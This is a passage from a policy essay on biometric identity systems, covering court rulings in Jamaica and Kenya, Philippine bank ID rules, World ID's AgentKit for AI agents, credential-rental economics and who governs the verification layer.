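Jamaica's Supreme Court went further in April 2019. Three judges unanimously struck down an entire law that required everyone in the country to enrol in a biometric ID system and made refusal an offence. They found that compulsory collection on this scale violated the right to privacy, and that the state hadn't shown why it needed so much data. They also found that the law treated Jamaicans unequally, because citizens would have needed the new ID for public services that foreigners could get with other documents. Parliament passed a new law in 2021 that made enrolment voluntary.

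Kenya's courts concentrated on procedure. In 2019, the government collected fingerprints and other data from people across the country for an ID system called Huduma Namba. Community groups challenged it, including the Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members had long faced extra vetting when applying for IDs. In January 2020, the High Court struck down the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates, and said the government shouldn't process the other data until it had proper data protection rules in place.

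The government announced the rollout of the cards in November 2020 anyway. The Katiba Institute, which later sued World, challenged it in court because nobody had carried out a data protection impact assessment. The state replied that it had collected the data before the Data Protection Act came into force. Judge Jairus Ngaah of the High Court of Kenya held in *Republic v Joe Mucheru* (2021) that the Act still applied, because the constitution already protected privacy when collection began. He said the state had "put the cart before the horse" and quashed the rollout.

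The High Court applied the same duty to World in 2025. Kenya is therefore one of the few countries where a court has held both the government and a private company to one standard for biometric enrolment.

Katiba could go straight to court, as it later did against World. The judge found that its fellow applicant, the constitutional scholar Yash Pal Ghai, should have complained to the Data Commissioner first or asked the court for an exemption, because the case concerned his own data. The Commissioner had argued that the case should go through her office, even though it was against the government that had appointed her.

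The 2021 ruling stopped the Huduma Namba rollout but didn't make it much easier to stop its replacement. Kenya's next government introduced a similar system, Maisha Namba, which Katiba also challenged. The High Court suspended it in December 2023 and again in July 2024, but lifted each order within three months. The orders were temporary, so they didn't settle whether the government had assessed the risks properly, and officials could issue cards in the meantime.

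### The Philippines connects its banks

The Philippine central bank (BSP) told banks in a 2025 memorandum to accept the national ID as sufficient proof of identity (BSP, 2025). A draft that followed in August 2026 would require banks, digital lenders and e-wallets to connect their systems to the government's database, according to *Banks, e-wallets to be required to link to national ID, says BSP* (Ta-Asan, 2026).

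Under the Philippine central bank's draft rule, financial institutions would check new customers by face, fingerprint or ID number. ID Tech Wire's *Philippine Central Bank Proposes Mandatory National ID Authentication for Financial Institutions* says that institutions with large digital businesses would have three months to comply after the final rule, and the rest would have six. Institutions could still accept other documents if a customer has no national ID or the service is down. Because the duty would fall on the institution rather than the customer, a headline about "mandatory" ID could easily mislead customers.

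Banks now often rely on a photograph of a card, which a fraudster can forge. Checking the register directly, as the plan proposes, is safer, and it could also help people who have never had a passport or driving licence. By May 2026, 24.4 million people, or 61% of the users signed up by GCash, the country's leading e-wallet, had used the national ID to open their accounts (Liang, 2026, *24.4M Filipinos use national ID to open GCash accounts*).

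BSP's governor, Eli Remolona, made the inclusion argument at a forum covered by Context.ph (2025), saying, "The more people we onboard, the more valuable the National ID becomes". But once nearly every customer opens an account with a selfie, a bank has little reason to keep staff who can handle a birth certificate and a letter from the village. The final rule could guard against this by setting a time limit for the alternative route and requiring banks to report how many people they turned away.

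### Who can change the system, and who can leave

The Philippine register runs on MOSIP, a free, open-source ID platform developed at a university in Bangalore with money from foundations. Morocco and Ethiopia also use it. A government that buys a closed system may find that only the original supplier can repair or extend it, and that switching to another would be very expensive. A government that uses MOSIP can inspect the code and hire a different supplier.

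MOSIP doesn't make governments fully independent of suppliers, because it doesn't include the software that matches fingerprints, irises and faces. Governments buy that separately, and each supplier converts the images into its own format. To change supplier, a government needs the original images for the new software to process. Keeping them protects it from being locked in, but also leaves more for a thief to steal. India reduced its dependence by using three competing matching systems from the start. According to Kanchwala, UIDAI is also building its own large-scale computing capacity because of concerns about relying on commercial cloud companies.

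Open-source software doesn't let a Filipino move her record to a different issuer, and residents usually can't leave a national register and keep the services tied to it. World's users could at least ask for deletion, and a regulator or court could order it for all of them. People who object to a state register have to persuade a court or a parliament to make enrolment voluntary, as people in Jamaica did.

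## How the proof is used when AI agents act online

A website can check that an account belongs to a person without learning her name, whether the proof comes from a state register or an Orb. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argued for credentials that prove only that the holder is a person. Their proposal built on anonymous credentials, an idea from the 1980s, and on existing proof-of-personhood systems. They suggested that people could also use such credentials to vouch for their AI agents. The 32 authors worked at OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford, Harvard and about twenty other organisations. They thanked Sandro Herbig of Tools for Humanity, now the company's president, for explaining how existing systems worked, but did not endorse World or any other product.

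### Two requirements and some warnings

Adler and colleagues define a personhood credential by two requirements. An issuer may give each person only one, and should recheck holders periodically so that a thief or buyer can't keep using someone else's credential. The holder's use of it must also be unlinkable, meaning that nobody can connect her activity on different websites, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

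The limit applies per issuer because the authors wanted people to have a choice of several issuers. Someone with credentials from three issuers could open three accounts on a website that accepts all three. The authors thought this was acceptable because three accounts per person do little damage compared with three thousand, and a single issuer would have a lot of power over everyone.

The scheme depends on AI systems being unable to turn up in person or break good cryptography. The authors thought both limits held in 2024, but the second needs regular rechecking, because cryptography is only safe while certain mathematical problems stay hard for AI systems too.

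The paper says credentials should help against fake personas, against banned users who come back under new names, and against a newer trick in which an agent admits to being an AI but claims to act for a customer who doesn't exist. A buyer on an auction site could send ten such agents with very low bids to make the seller think the goods are worth little. If each agent had to carry a credential, the site would see that all ten acted for one person, without learning who.

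The paper acknowledged several risks. Some 850 million people had no official identity document, so credentials built on state ID would exclude them at first. Dissidents might stop speaking if they believed, even wrongly, that a credential could expose them. And if people could lend their credentials undetected, "authentication farms" might appear, where workers pass the check and then hand the account to a bot. Bots already get past CAPTCHAs this way, for a fraction of a cent each.

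### From a paper to products

In March 2026, World released a test version of AgentKit, a set of tools that lets people lend their World ID to an AI agent. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes how AgentKit works with x402, a payment protocol for agents developed by Coinbase and Cloudflare. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that in June World opened AgentKit to anyone with a verified World ID and a supported agent, such as Claude Code or Codex. In October, World combined AgentKit with its identity app and its Zoom product in an offer to financial firms, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026).

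World's announcements list paying customers alongside companies that are only experimenting. The best evidence of real use comes from companies that publish their own instructions for using the proof. Two have done so: Exa, a search engine for AI agents, in *World AgentKit*, and Browserbase, which rents out web browsers that agents can control.

| Company | What it uses the proof for | Latest known status |
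|---|---|---|
| Exa | Free searches for agents with a verified person behind them | In service |
| Browserbase | Browsers reserved for such agents | In service |
| World's demonstration shop | One free hat per person | Customers claimed all 500 hats |
| Zoom | A "human" badge on video calls | Available to business customers since 18 October 2026 |
| Bain Capital, VanEck, Pantera, OpenExchange, Outtake | The Zoom badge | "Design partners", October 2026 |
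| Tinder | Checking that a person is behind a profile | Extending a Japanese pilot to the United States, April 2026 |
| DocuSign | Checking that a person signed | Testing, April 2026 |
| Okta, Vercel | Checking that a person approved an agent's action | Developing tools with World, April 2026 |
| Banks | Payments, trades and client requests | None named at the October launch |

Jeff John Roberts wrote in October, in Nusca's newsletter for Fortune, that Bain Capital and VanEck were adopting the technology. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, cites the news site The Block, which said the partners were still exploring it. That wording fits the label "design partner" better. Torpey also points out that Bain Capital's crypto arm bought World's tokens in 2025 and again in July 2026, in a sale that Pantera led. Firms that profit if World succeeds have a reason to try its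 products, so their interest is weak evidence of demand from anyone else.

### One search, step by step

Exa documents the whole exchange between an agent and a website. Suppose a woman in Buenos Aires who has been to an Orb wants her agent to search the web.

1. She creates a pair of keys for the agent, called a wallet because it can also hold cryptocurrency. The agent signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check them against the wallet's public address.
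2. She registers that address by scanning a code with World's app. Her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a valid World ID. A public register called AgentBook, which runs on World's blockchain, then records the address next to an anonymous number that stands for her.
3. The agent asks Exa for a search. Exa replies that payment is required, and adds a challenge containing the time, Exa's web address and a random number.
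4. The agent signs the challenge and sends it back. Because each challenge is new, nobody can copy an old answer and use it again.
5. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and finds the woman's number.
6. If that number has used fewer than 100 free searches this month, Exa runs the search and adds one to the count. Otherwise the agent has to pay in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar.

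If a person registers a second agent, it has the same number as the first and shares its allowance. Exa counts searches and page downloads separately, so each person gets 100 of each.

The agent never holds the user's World ID, only a key that she has approved. If the key leaks, she still has her credential, but the thief can use up her allowance. Exa's instructions describe registration as a one-time step and mention no later check that she still controls the agent. This falls short of the periodic rechecks that Adler and colleagues wanted.

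World tested the same method on shopping by offering 500 "Human in the Loop" hats. Unchained reports that agents found the shop through Exa, applied a discount code and completed the orders, and that each verified person could get only one hat. Buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and Britain claimed all 500, and nobody got an extra hat by creating more agents.

A developer in Kyoto who writes as bykamo describes one of these orders in *I Bought a $100 Hat for $0*. Both the hat and the delivery were free. The shop ran on Shopify, which Axios had listed among World's new integrations in April, but the agent needed only Shopify's public product data and an ordinary discount link. The check took place on a server run by World.

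### What each side learns

Exa learns what the agent searched for, the agent's wallet address and the woman's anonymous number. It doesn't receive her name or any data about her eyes. Exa can read the public register itself, so World doesn't have to be told about each search.

This is still less private than using World ID directly. A person who proves her humanity herself gives each website a different nullifier, but AgentBook gives every site the same number for her, which makes the limit per person work. If the woman's agent uses both Exa and Browserbase, the two companies could compare records and see that they share a customer. Giving each company a different wallet wouldn't help her, because both wallets lead to the same number in the register.

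AgentKit, as Exa and bykamo describe it, therefore doesn't meet the second requirement of Adler and colleagues. World could fix this by having the phone produce a separate proof for each website. But the woman would then have to approve every new site, which is the sort of chore she wanted an agent to take over.

Payments can reveal even more. Browserbase notes that one wallet can prove a person is behind the agent and also pay for the agent's sessions. The payments are on a public blockchain, so anyone who knows the wallet's address can read its history. If the wallet's owner bought its USDC on an exchange that had checked her passport, the exchange could connect that history to her name.

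The hat order shows how a shop might do the same. bykamo noticed that the discount code ended in the same characters as the number in AgentBook, and liked the design because it limits each person to one code without a separate database. But a shop also has the customer's name and delivery address. With the code, it could search AgentBook for the matching entry and then recognise her agents anywhere else they appear. The eight matching characters shown in the developer's post, each with 16 possible values, give about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to pick out one person among 18 million with more than 99% certainty. World's server also received the product's web address, so World could see what the agent was buying.

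### A bank needs to know more than whether there is a person

World announced its offer to banks on 18 October 2026, at a conference in Las Vegas. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents* (2026) quotes World calling the offer its "first industry-specific push". According to FinWave Japan, the tools are meant for staff and customers, and cover trades, client requests and video calls.

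Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay $5,000 from a customer's account. The bank needs to know whether the account holder authorised this agent to make this payment. AgentKit's proof shows only that some verified person registered the agent, and a thief with a World ID could register one too. The bank therefore has to link the agent's key to the account beforehand, perhaps when the customer visits a branch. After that, the agent's signature shows that the request comes from the customer's agent, even if she has never been verified at an Orb.

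A uniqueness check could still help the bank catch someone who opens several accounts under false names to collect joining bonuses or launder money. But the law generally requires banks to record their customers' names. A bank that also recorded the AgentBook number would know the name of a person who is supposed to be anonymous everywhere else.

GLEIF (2026), the foundation that runs a worldwide system of ID codes for companies, has proposed an "agent mandate credential" that is closer to what banks need. It would let an agent prove which organisation it works for and what that organisation has authorised it to do. Security companies are working on ways for individuals to approve what agents do. In *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*, Burt (2026) reports that one company, Token, has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents and that another, Proof, is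 developing signed authorisations. A bank could use either kind of approval without comparing the customer's biometrics with those of millions of other people.

### The badge on a video call

A caller needs three matching pictures to get a badge on Zoom: the face image from the Orb, a live selfie and a frame from the video call. Torpey retells a case that World uses to advertise the badge. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a call in which every other participant was a deepfake. Requiring everyone on the call to have a badge would probably have prevented this, because a fraudster who appears on screen with the finance director's face can't match it to his own Orb picture.

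He could still appear with his own face, use his own World ID and get a genuine badge under a false name. The badge works best among colleagues who know each other's faces.

When Zoom (2026) announced the partnership, it said that it receives none of the personal data. But Zoom supplies the video frame, and it has to know who passed so that it can display the badge on their account, which usually has a name on it.

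One check keeps the badge active for 24 hours by default, and Torpey reports that employers can extend this to 30 days. Someone who took over the account during that time might also get the badge. Zoom lets the host ask for a new check during a call, and a careful company would do so before moving money.

World offers to put an Orb in the client's office so staff can enrol there. An employee may find it harder to refuse her boss than to walk past an Orb in a shopping mall, even though nobody offers her tokens.

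### What the proof leaves open

A valid proof from an agent establishes three facts: someone whom World hadn't already enrolled passed the check at an Orb, whoever held that person's credential later approved the agent's key, and that key signed this request. In eWeek's *Sam Altman-Backed Startup Aims to Verify Humans Behind AI Transactions*, Tiago Sada, the product chief of Tools for Humanity, similarly says the badge means there is "a real and a unique human", and adds that websites can still block users they suspect of bad faith.

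An agent can present the proof while its owner is asleep. With x402, an agent can pay without asking its owner to approve each step. Its signature is still valid if it misunderstands her instructions or follows commands that an attacker has hidden on a web page.

If an agent misbehaves, a website can suspend the person behind it. This is a much heavier penalty than an ordinary ban, because that person can't get a second credential and start again. Adler and colleagues see this as a useful form of accountability, but acknowledge that anyone who wants to sue over damage the agent caused needs a name, which the credential doesn't provide. If an attacker hijacks someone's agent and uses it to send spam, the website may suspend the victim instead of the attacker, perhaps permanently.

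### What it costs to rent a thousand people

The proof also can't rule out that the holder has rented out her credential. Reporters have found people selling World accounts outright for about $30. Nobody seems to have published a rental price, so suppose it is $10 a month. That is a little less than a day's pay at Manila's minimum wage, or the pay for about an hour and a half of work at the American federal minimum.

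A website allows each person 10 accounts, and a buyer rents 1,000 credentials:

- He pays 1,000 × $10 = $10,000 a month.
- He can open 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 accounts.
- Each account costs him $10,000 ÷ 10,000 = $1 a month.

If the rent is *r* and the website allows *k* accounts per person, each account costs the attacker *r*/*k*. The attack is worthwhile if an account brings in more than that. The website can choose *k* but can't set the rent.

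| Accounts allowed per person | Accounts from 1,000 credentials | Monthly cost per account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $10 |
| 10 | 10,000 | $1 |
| 100 | 100,000 | $0.10 |

For a political campaign or a company that wants fake reviews, 10,000 accounts for $10,000 a month would be cheap. Exa is less exposed because, at the same rent, a buyer gets 100 free searches and 100 page downloads for $10, and gains only if they are worth more than 5 cents each on average. The hats were much more exposed, since a $10 rental would have brought in a $100 hat. All 500 went to different verified people, but one buyer could still have obtained several of them.

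Limiting accounts per person also makes the site's other defences more effective. Suppose moderators have a 5% chance of catching each of the buyer's accounts in a given month. If the accounts are unconnected, they close about 500 of the 10,000. If ten accounts share a credential, catching one lets the site close all ten. The chance that a whole group escapes is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the site closes roughly 4,000 accounts. The people who rented out those 400 credentials for $10 each are also banned.

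AgentKit probably makes renting easier. The buyer can create a wallet, send its registration code to someone in another country and pay her to scan it. She keeps her phone, he keeps the key, and they never have to meet. A website could make this harder by asking her to show her face each time, but then nobody's agent could work while its owner slept. A monthly face check would be a reasonable compromise, because the buyer would have to find all 1,000 people again each month, while honest users would lose a few seconds.

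Most people who would rent out a credential for $10 a month live in countries where $10 buys a lot. The price of attacking an American website with rented credentials may therefore depend on wages in a city like Manila, and would rise if people there had better ways to earn money.

### Other ways to vet an agent

Signed agent identities let a website check whose software is visiting. Under Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, the company that runs an agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. Base's *Agent registration* describes a similar public register for agents on Base, a blockchain, with a separate register for reputation. A website can use either system to catch a program that falsely claims to come from a well-known company, but it cannot tell how many people are behind the agents, since one customer can run a thousand properly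 signed agents.

With device attestation, a chip in a phone signs a statement that the phone is genuine and is running unmodified software. This stops an attacker from simulating a thousand phones on one server, but not from buying a thousand second-hand ones. Adler and colleagues make the same objection to phone numbers, email addresses and hardware security keys, none of which is scarce enough to show that two users are different people. An honest user may also fail the check if her phone is old or shared with her family.

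Charging for access is simpler, and an agent can pay without revealing anything about its owner's body. But the same fee is a bigger burden for a poorer user, and Adler and colleagues note that a fee won't stop an attack that earns more than it costs. An engineer at the World Foundation told DL Research that payments add friction but can't enforce uniqueness. World sells the alternative, but the point is correct, because a rich person can buy a thousand votes in a poll that charges $1 for each.

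A refundable deposit is better for honest people because they get their money back. With a $10 deposit and a 5% chance of losing it, an attacker expects to lose 50 cents per account. But an honest user in Manila has to do without most of a day's pay until the refund.

People can also vouch for one another. Proof of Humanity, a system that relies partly on vouching, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022, according to figures Adler and colleagues collected. World had six million sign-ups by July 2024. Vouching needs no special hardware or government documents, so it could suit a village savings group whose members have known each other for years. It works badly for migrants and anyone else who doesn't yet know a member.

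| Method | What it proves | What an attacker needs for 1,000 fakes | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World ID with AgentKit | A unique person once enrolled and approved this agent | 1,000 people willing to rent | Anyone who can't reach an Orb or refuses the scan |
| Signed agent identity | Which operator's software is visiting | One accepted operator | Small developers whom websites don't recognise |
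| Company mandate | Which organisation the agent works for and what it may do | 1,000 registered companies, or one if the site doesn't limit agents | Individuals and informal businesses |
| Device attestation | The request comes from a genuine device | 1,000 phones | People with old, shared or modified phones |
| Payment | Somebody paid | 1,000 times the fee | People with little money or no way to pay online |
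| Refundable deposit | Somebody has money to lose | 1,000 times the deposit, most of it returned | People who can't spare the deposit |
| Vouching | Existing members accept this person | Colluding or careless members | People without contacts in the network |

### The case for judging conduct instead

Some websites don't need any of these methods. A shop that receives full payment and ships the goods has no obvious reason to care whether its customer is human. Verified people can still send spam, and some unverified programs are useful, so it makes sense to look first at what a visitor does. A site can limit how fast any account posts, delay payouts to new sellers and block those who cheat. These measures work on both people and agents without requiring anyone to hand over biometrics.

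Monitoring each account's behaviour is a poor way to detect abuse when the harm comes from one person using many accounts. If someone controls a thousand accounts and each votes once in a poll or takes one free trial, no single account does anything wrong. The site can detect the abuse only if it knows that the accounts belong to the same person. Reputation systems have a related problem, because a cheat with a bad record can start again with a new account. If the site protects itself by distrusting all newcomers, it penalises honest ones too. Monitoring also reduces privacy, since the site has to watch everyone closely to find the few who cheat, and it gets harder as AI agents become better at acting like ordinary users.

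Websites should judge conduct by default and ask for proof of personhood only when they hand out something each person should get once, such as a vote, a rationed ticket or a free allowance. Most purchases aren't limited in this way, so they shouldn't require proof.

Even an optional proof can become hard to refuse. Drawing on economics, Adler and colleagues argue that if trustworthy people can easily prove that their agents have a person behind them, most will do so, and websites will start to suspect agents without proof. Adler and colleagues present this as an advantage, because it would expose bad actors without forcing anyone to enrol.

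But the argument only works if every trustworthy person can get the proof. AgentKit requires an Orb check. Sada told Axios in April that most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles would soon be within five to ten minutes of an Orb. A developer in Nairobi or Bogotá can't visit one in her own country, because a court or regulator stopped the scanning there. A website would be wrong to treat her agent as suspicious because it lacks the proof. Exa's rule is less restrictive because her agent can still search, but she has to pay from the first search for what a verified user gets free.

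## Who controls the verification layer

Private organisations, as well as courts and regulators, could keep a developer in Nairobi from getting or using a World ID. Tools for Humanity could decide not to send an Orb to Kenya even if the courts allowed it. If she enrolled abroad, a website could still reject her World ID. How she could challenge a decision, if at all, depends on who made it.

### From the Orb to the website

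World's servers must check that an iris code came from a genuine Orb, so somebody has to keep a list of genuine Orbs. In their own design, Wang and colleagues call the keeper of this list the device authority and treat it as a root of trust, meaning that everything else relies on its honesty. Whoever runs the list can admit a new manufacturer or cut off every device in a country. Fortune (2023) reported that Tools for Humanity was the only company making Orbs, at a cost of thousands of dollars each, although it had published the designs. The company's chief executive, Alex Blania, expected it to become one of many makers. Tools for Humanity still supplies the hardware, and no rival seems to have appeared.

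The three computing parties, which Tools for Humanity has described as academic institutions, have to work together to compare iris codes, so any one of them could halt enrolment by switching off its servers. In its account of its governance, the World Foundation doesn't say who appoints the parties or who can replace them. A body that could replace two of them could choose two that would collude to rebuild the codes.

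The code in Worldcoin's *World ID Protocol* repository is public. The Foundation runs reference services for the protocol, but developers may replace these with their own. Ordinary users depend more on World App, which Tools for Humanity owns and operates, according to Biometric Update. An update to the app can change what people see and which requests their phones answer. Apple and Google could also remove the app from their stores, as the Philippine privacy commission wanted.

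The latest version, World ID 4.0, changes who can cancel or restore a credential. Coinlive reports that holders can now replace or revoke their own keys and appoint a recovery agent in case they lose them. This should help with lost phones, but it gives the agent some power over the credential. World ID 4.0 also uses a group of servers to help each phone compute its nullifiers. The method is designed to keep the servers from seeing what they help compute, but if they stopped responding, nobody could make a new proof.

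In June 2026, Tools for Humanity made the year's most important decision about eligibility when it adopted a business plan that concentrates on five countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America. According to EconoTimes, World's newer identity app is available in more than 150 countries, so a Kenyan may be able to install it but have to travel abroad to reach an Orb.

Each website decides which issuers to accept. World ID 4.0 introduced a register of relying parties, the services that request proofs. The register lets a phone recognise who is asking for a proof, which helps against phishing, and it is a step towards charging fees. Whoever runs the register might also be able to refuse a website.

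| Decision | Who makes it for World | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Which devices count as Orbs | Tools for Humanity makes them; the governance documents name no separate certifier | National rules on importing and approving equipment |
| Whether an applicant is a duplicate | Three computing parties | All three have to take part |
| What the software does | Tools for Humanity for the app, the Foundation for the reference services | Public code; Apple's and Google's app stores |
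| Where people can enrol | Mostly Tools for Humanity | Regulators and courts |
| Whether a credential keeps working | The holder and any recovery agent for her keys; the issuer for her entry on the list | No independent appeal body named |
| Which proofs a website accepts | The website | Its own customers, and local law |
| What websites pay | The Foundation | Websites can use another issuer |

### A foundation that nobody owns

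Tools for Humanity passed the protocol to the World Foundation shortly before the 2023 launch. Formally, the company is now a supplier of software, hardware and support for local operations. The Foundation is a Cayman Islands company with no owners or shareholders. Its four directors are Chris Waclawek, Phillip Sippl, a firm belonging to Pascal Weinberger, and a professional director based in the islands. The Foundation is the only member and director of World Assets, a British Virgin Islands company that distributes the tokens set aside for the community.

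The founding documents allow for a DAO, an organisation whose members vote through software. The DAO could send recommendations to the board, which would have to carry them out "with best efforts", subject to the directors' legal duties. A director who thought a recommendation would harm the Foundation could therefore refuse it. World's leaders told Fortune in 2023 that decisions would pass to a more democratic body of this kind. According to PYMNTS, the Foundation still described a decentralised protocol as an aim in July 2026.

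Much would depend on whether votes were counted by token or by person. CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023) reports that, at launch, 75% of the 10 billion tokens were for the community, 13.5% for investors in Tools for Humanity, 9.8% for the initial development team and 1.7% for a reserve. The insiders' share, including the reserve, had risen from 20% to 25%. On its website, Tools for Humanity counts about 932 million tokens distributed and 18.04 million people verified, or roughly 52 tokens each. The investors and the team were allotted 2.33 billion between them, two and a half times as many. If each token carried one vote, they could outvote all the enrollees combined, even if no enrollee had ever sold a token. The enrollees would win easily if each World ID carried one vote instead, and World could hold such a vote because it has built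 a system for counting each person once.

The Foundation and the company also depend on each other for money and equipment. Crowdfund Insider's *World Foundation Remains Focused on Building WLD-Native Economy Across World Protocol* reports that the Foundation transferred 93.7 million WLD to Tools for Humanity for completing project milestones. That payment equalled about a tenth of everything distributed to enrollees. The Foundation could in principle hire another company, but it would need one that makes Orbs.

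### Who has paid for it

World has raised money by selling shares in Tools for Humanity and by selling tokens.

| When | What investors bought | Amount | Known investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | Shares in Tools for Humanity | Roughly $240 million | Andreessen Horowitz, Khosla Ventures, Reid Hoffman |
| May 2025 | WLD tokens | $135 million | Bain Capital Crypto, among others |
| March 2026 | WLD tokens, sold privately | About $65 million | Four undisclosed buyers |
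| July 2026 | WLD tokens, locked for a year | $52.5 million | Pantera, Eightco, Bain Capital Crypto, Susquehanna Crypto, Selini Capital |

The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup* gives the total for shares, and The Paypers lists the July buyers. The three token sales together raised about $252 million, slightly more than the shares did.

In March, four buyers received about 239 million tokens within a week, according to Value the Markets' *World Foundation Closes $65 Million in WLD Token Sales Through OTC Transactions*. That is a quarter of the number World has ever distributed to enrollees. At the sale price of 27 cents a token, the average enrollee's 52 tokens would be worth about $14. The money was meant for research, making Orbs and expanding the project. By October the token had fallen around 95% from its highest price, as Torpey notes,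 so the project must sell ever more tokens or find another source of income.

The Foundation hopes that fees from applications will provide income. At one cent each, the 475 million proofs recorded by July 2026 would have brought in $4.75 million over three years, less than a tenth of what the July sale raised. World therefore needs far more use, much higher prices or both. A bank could easily pay a dollar to check a large transfer, but a Kenyan news site could not pay that much to check each commenter. This gives World a commercial reason to put richer customers first, even if its directors value inclusion.

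Tools for Humanity has also been losing senior staff. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026) cites a Business Insider report that the company employed more than 500 people before the June layoffs. The heads of information security and of legal affairs and privacy, who would have answered a regulator's questions about deletion, had both left in the preceding months.

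### Altman's two companies

Altman runs OpenAI and also chairs Tools for Humanity, where he takes an active role. He opened the April 2026 launch of World ID 4.0, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. Torpey also cites Sora 2, an OpenAI video app whose feed quickly filled with realistic fake videos of Altman after its September 2025 launch.

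The better OpenAI's products become at imitating people, the more websites need a product like World ID. OpenAI could reduce that need by making its agents and videos easy to recognise at no charge, but its chief executive has an outside interest in not doing so. The conflict-of-interest argument doesn't depend on anyone having planned this situation. The chief executive could also influence which proof of being human becomes standard. If ChatGPT gave better terms to people with a World ID, other issuers would struggle to compete.

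Torpey quotes the company's product chief, Tiago Sada, in the nearest thing to a reply from the company. Sada said people understand that they don't have to hand their photos to Altman or anyone at World, and pointed to the open-source code. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that OpenAI will get people's iris pictures, but it doesn't address the complaint about incentives, which would apply even if World collected no pictures.

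A better defence of World is that Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese developers also make capable models, so websites would need protection from bots even if OpenAI closed. AgentKit works with Anthropic's Claude Code as well as OpenAI's Codex, which is mild evidence against favouritism. It is therefore hard to believe that Altman is creating the bot problem in order to sell World's solution. But he still has a conflict of interest, and the usual remedies would be easy to adopt. OpenAI could promise to accept any competent issuer, Altman could stay out of its decisions about proof of personhood, and both companies could publish what he stands to gain from World.

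### What open code can and can't do

World's supporters argue that open code and decentralisation leave no central power to abuse. They are partly right. Outsiders can search public code for back doors, and splitting the iris codes among three parties improved on World's early central server.

But neither measure gives an excluded person a way in. Suppose a group of engineers in Nairobi dislikes World's rules, copies all the code and starts a rival. The code doesn't include the fragments of 18 million iris codes, so the rival would start with an empty register, and anyone with a World ID could enrol again. The group would also need to obtain Orbs and persuade Zoom and other websites to accept its proofs.

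A fairer test of decentralisation is whether the system would still enrol someone whom Tools for Humanity and the Foundation both wanted to exclude. In late 2026 it would not, because she would need an Orb from the only known maker and the issuer would have to add her to its list. World has made it harder for any one body to read the data, but a few organisations still have the power to refuse people.

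### One company or the state

If most websites came to rely on World, a woman in Manila would be excluded from them if World did not make its Orbs available there or mistook her for somebody already enrolled. She could complain to the Philippine privacy commission, which can award compensation. In Kenya, the Data Protection Act lets people ask an organisation to reconsider a significant decision made solely by software. That right is well suited to false matches, but the company would have to review the match without exposing the stranger whose record caused it. Neither country's data protection regulator can make a company offer its service there.

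World withdrew its Orbs from France, India and Brazil within months of introducing them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023). Someone who has enrolled keeps her credential after the Orbs are gone, but if she loses her phone and has no recovery agent, she may have to travel abroad to recover the credential. An order to delete data can also hurt her, because the issuer has a reason to cancel the credential of anyone it can no longer recognise. A regulator could avoid this by requiring the company to let people choose between deleting their data and keeping a working credential, at least where the original consent was valid.

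If states become the main issuers, an applicant who is refused will have better remedies against the official who refused her than she would have against a foreign company. Kenyans have repeatedly taken the government to court over its ID systems. Filipinos can petition for a writ of habeas data, a court order that can require an official or a private body to disclose, correct or destroy information that threatens someone's life, liberty or security. These remedies are slow, and they help least where the state doubts that the applicant belongs to the country.

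A state will stay in its territory, though its citizens may leave. The operators of a foreign website could also stop accepting all credentials from Kenya if they suspected the government of issuing them to people who don't exist. A Kenyan court would have little power over a website that does no business in the country. If a court ordered the state to delete an unlawful register, everyone who relied on it for proof would lose that proof at once, which might make judges reluctant to give the order.

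### Phone makers, or several issuers

Apple and Google are in a strong position to control human verification because they already control the software on most phones. Either could let people use their phones to prove they are human, without building a new global register of irises. The proof would be weaker than an iris check, but good enough for many websites.

They could exclude people by suspending an account or ending support for an old model. Appeals would mostly go to the company's own staff, though local privacy and competition law would apply to some disputes. Foreign governments could exclude people too. In 2019, American trade restrictions forced Google to stop supplying its services for new Huawei phones worldwide. A customer in Nairobi had no say in that dispute and no realistic way to challenge it. But a deletion order would do less damage, because the key used to authenticate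 a phone is stored in the phone.

The last possibility is that websites accept several issuers using the same technical standards, so that somebody rejected by one can go to another. Much of the technical work is finished. The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, confirmed in July 2026 that its tests for issuers, digital wallets and relying parties were ready. In trials of whether different companies' products worked together, more than 90% of the tests for presenting credentials passed, as did 87% of those for issuing them. The tests only check whether software follows the standard, so an issuer could pass them and still turn away Kenyans unfairly.

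Common standards also create a new control point, because a website can't investigate every issuer itself. OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Federation for Wallet Architectures* (2026) adds a fourth party, the trust anchor, which the holder, the issuer and the website all trust. Trust Over IP's *Trust Registry Query Protocol (TRQP) v2.0* (2026) sets out a standard way for software to look up which authorities a register recognises. If the keeper of the register removes a Kenyan issuer, all of that issuer's customers could fail the check at once, through no fault of their own. They would probably have no contract with the keeper, only with the issuer.

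The World Foundation has itself argued for a mixed market. In August 2026 it sent American financial regulators a letter, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), about identity checks on customers of stablecoin issuers, companies whose tokens follow the value of the dollar. The foundation asked the regulators to recognise checks that a live human is present, as a supplement to ordinary identification, and not to endorse any one provider or biometric technology. It listed concentration among a few providers and exclusion of some users as risks. This is good advice, and it also suits a company with 18 million users that wants regulators to accept a new kind of product.

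| Main issuer | Who can exclude a person in Nairobi or Manila | Where she can appeal | If the issuer leaves or must delete its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | The company, its matching parties, websites | Local privacy authority and courts, with weak power over foreign firms | Credential may survive until she loses it or the issuer cancels it |
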